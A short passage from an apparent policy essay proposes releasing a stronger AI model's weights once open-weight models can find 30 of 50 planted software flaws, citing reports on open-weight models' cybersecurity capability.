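The board could repeat the test every six months and release the stronger version's weights once an open-weight model finds 30 of the 50 flaws. It shouldn't wait for every flaw to be fixed, because that might never happen. An open-weight model might find 30 fairly soon, because open-weight models have recently been only months behind closed ones on cybersecurity. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher had already used an open-weight model, Kimi K3, to find new flaws in real software. If the gap stayed that small, the university researchers could have the stronger version before the end of 2029.
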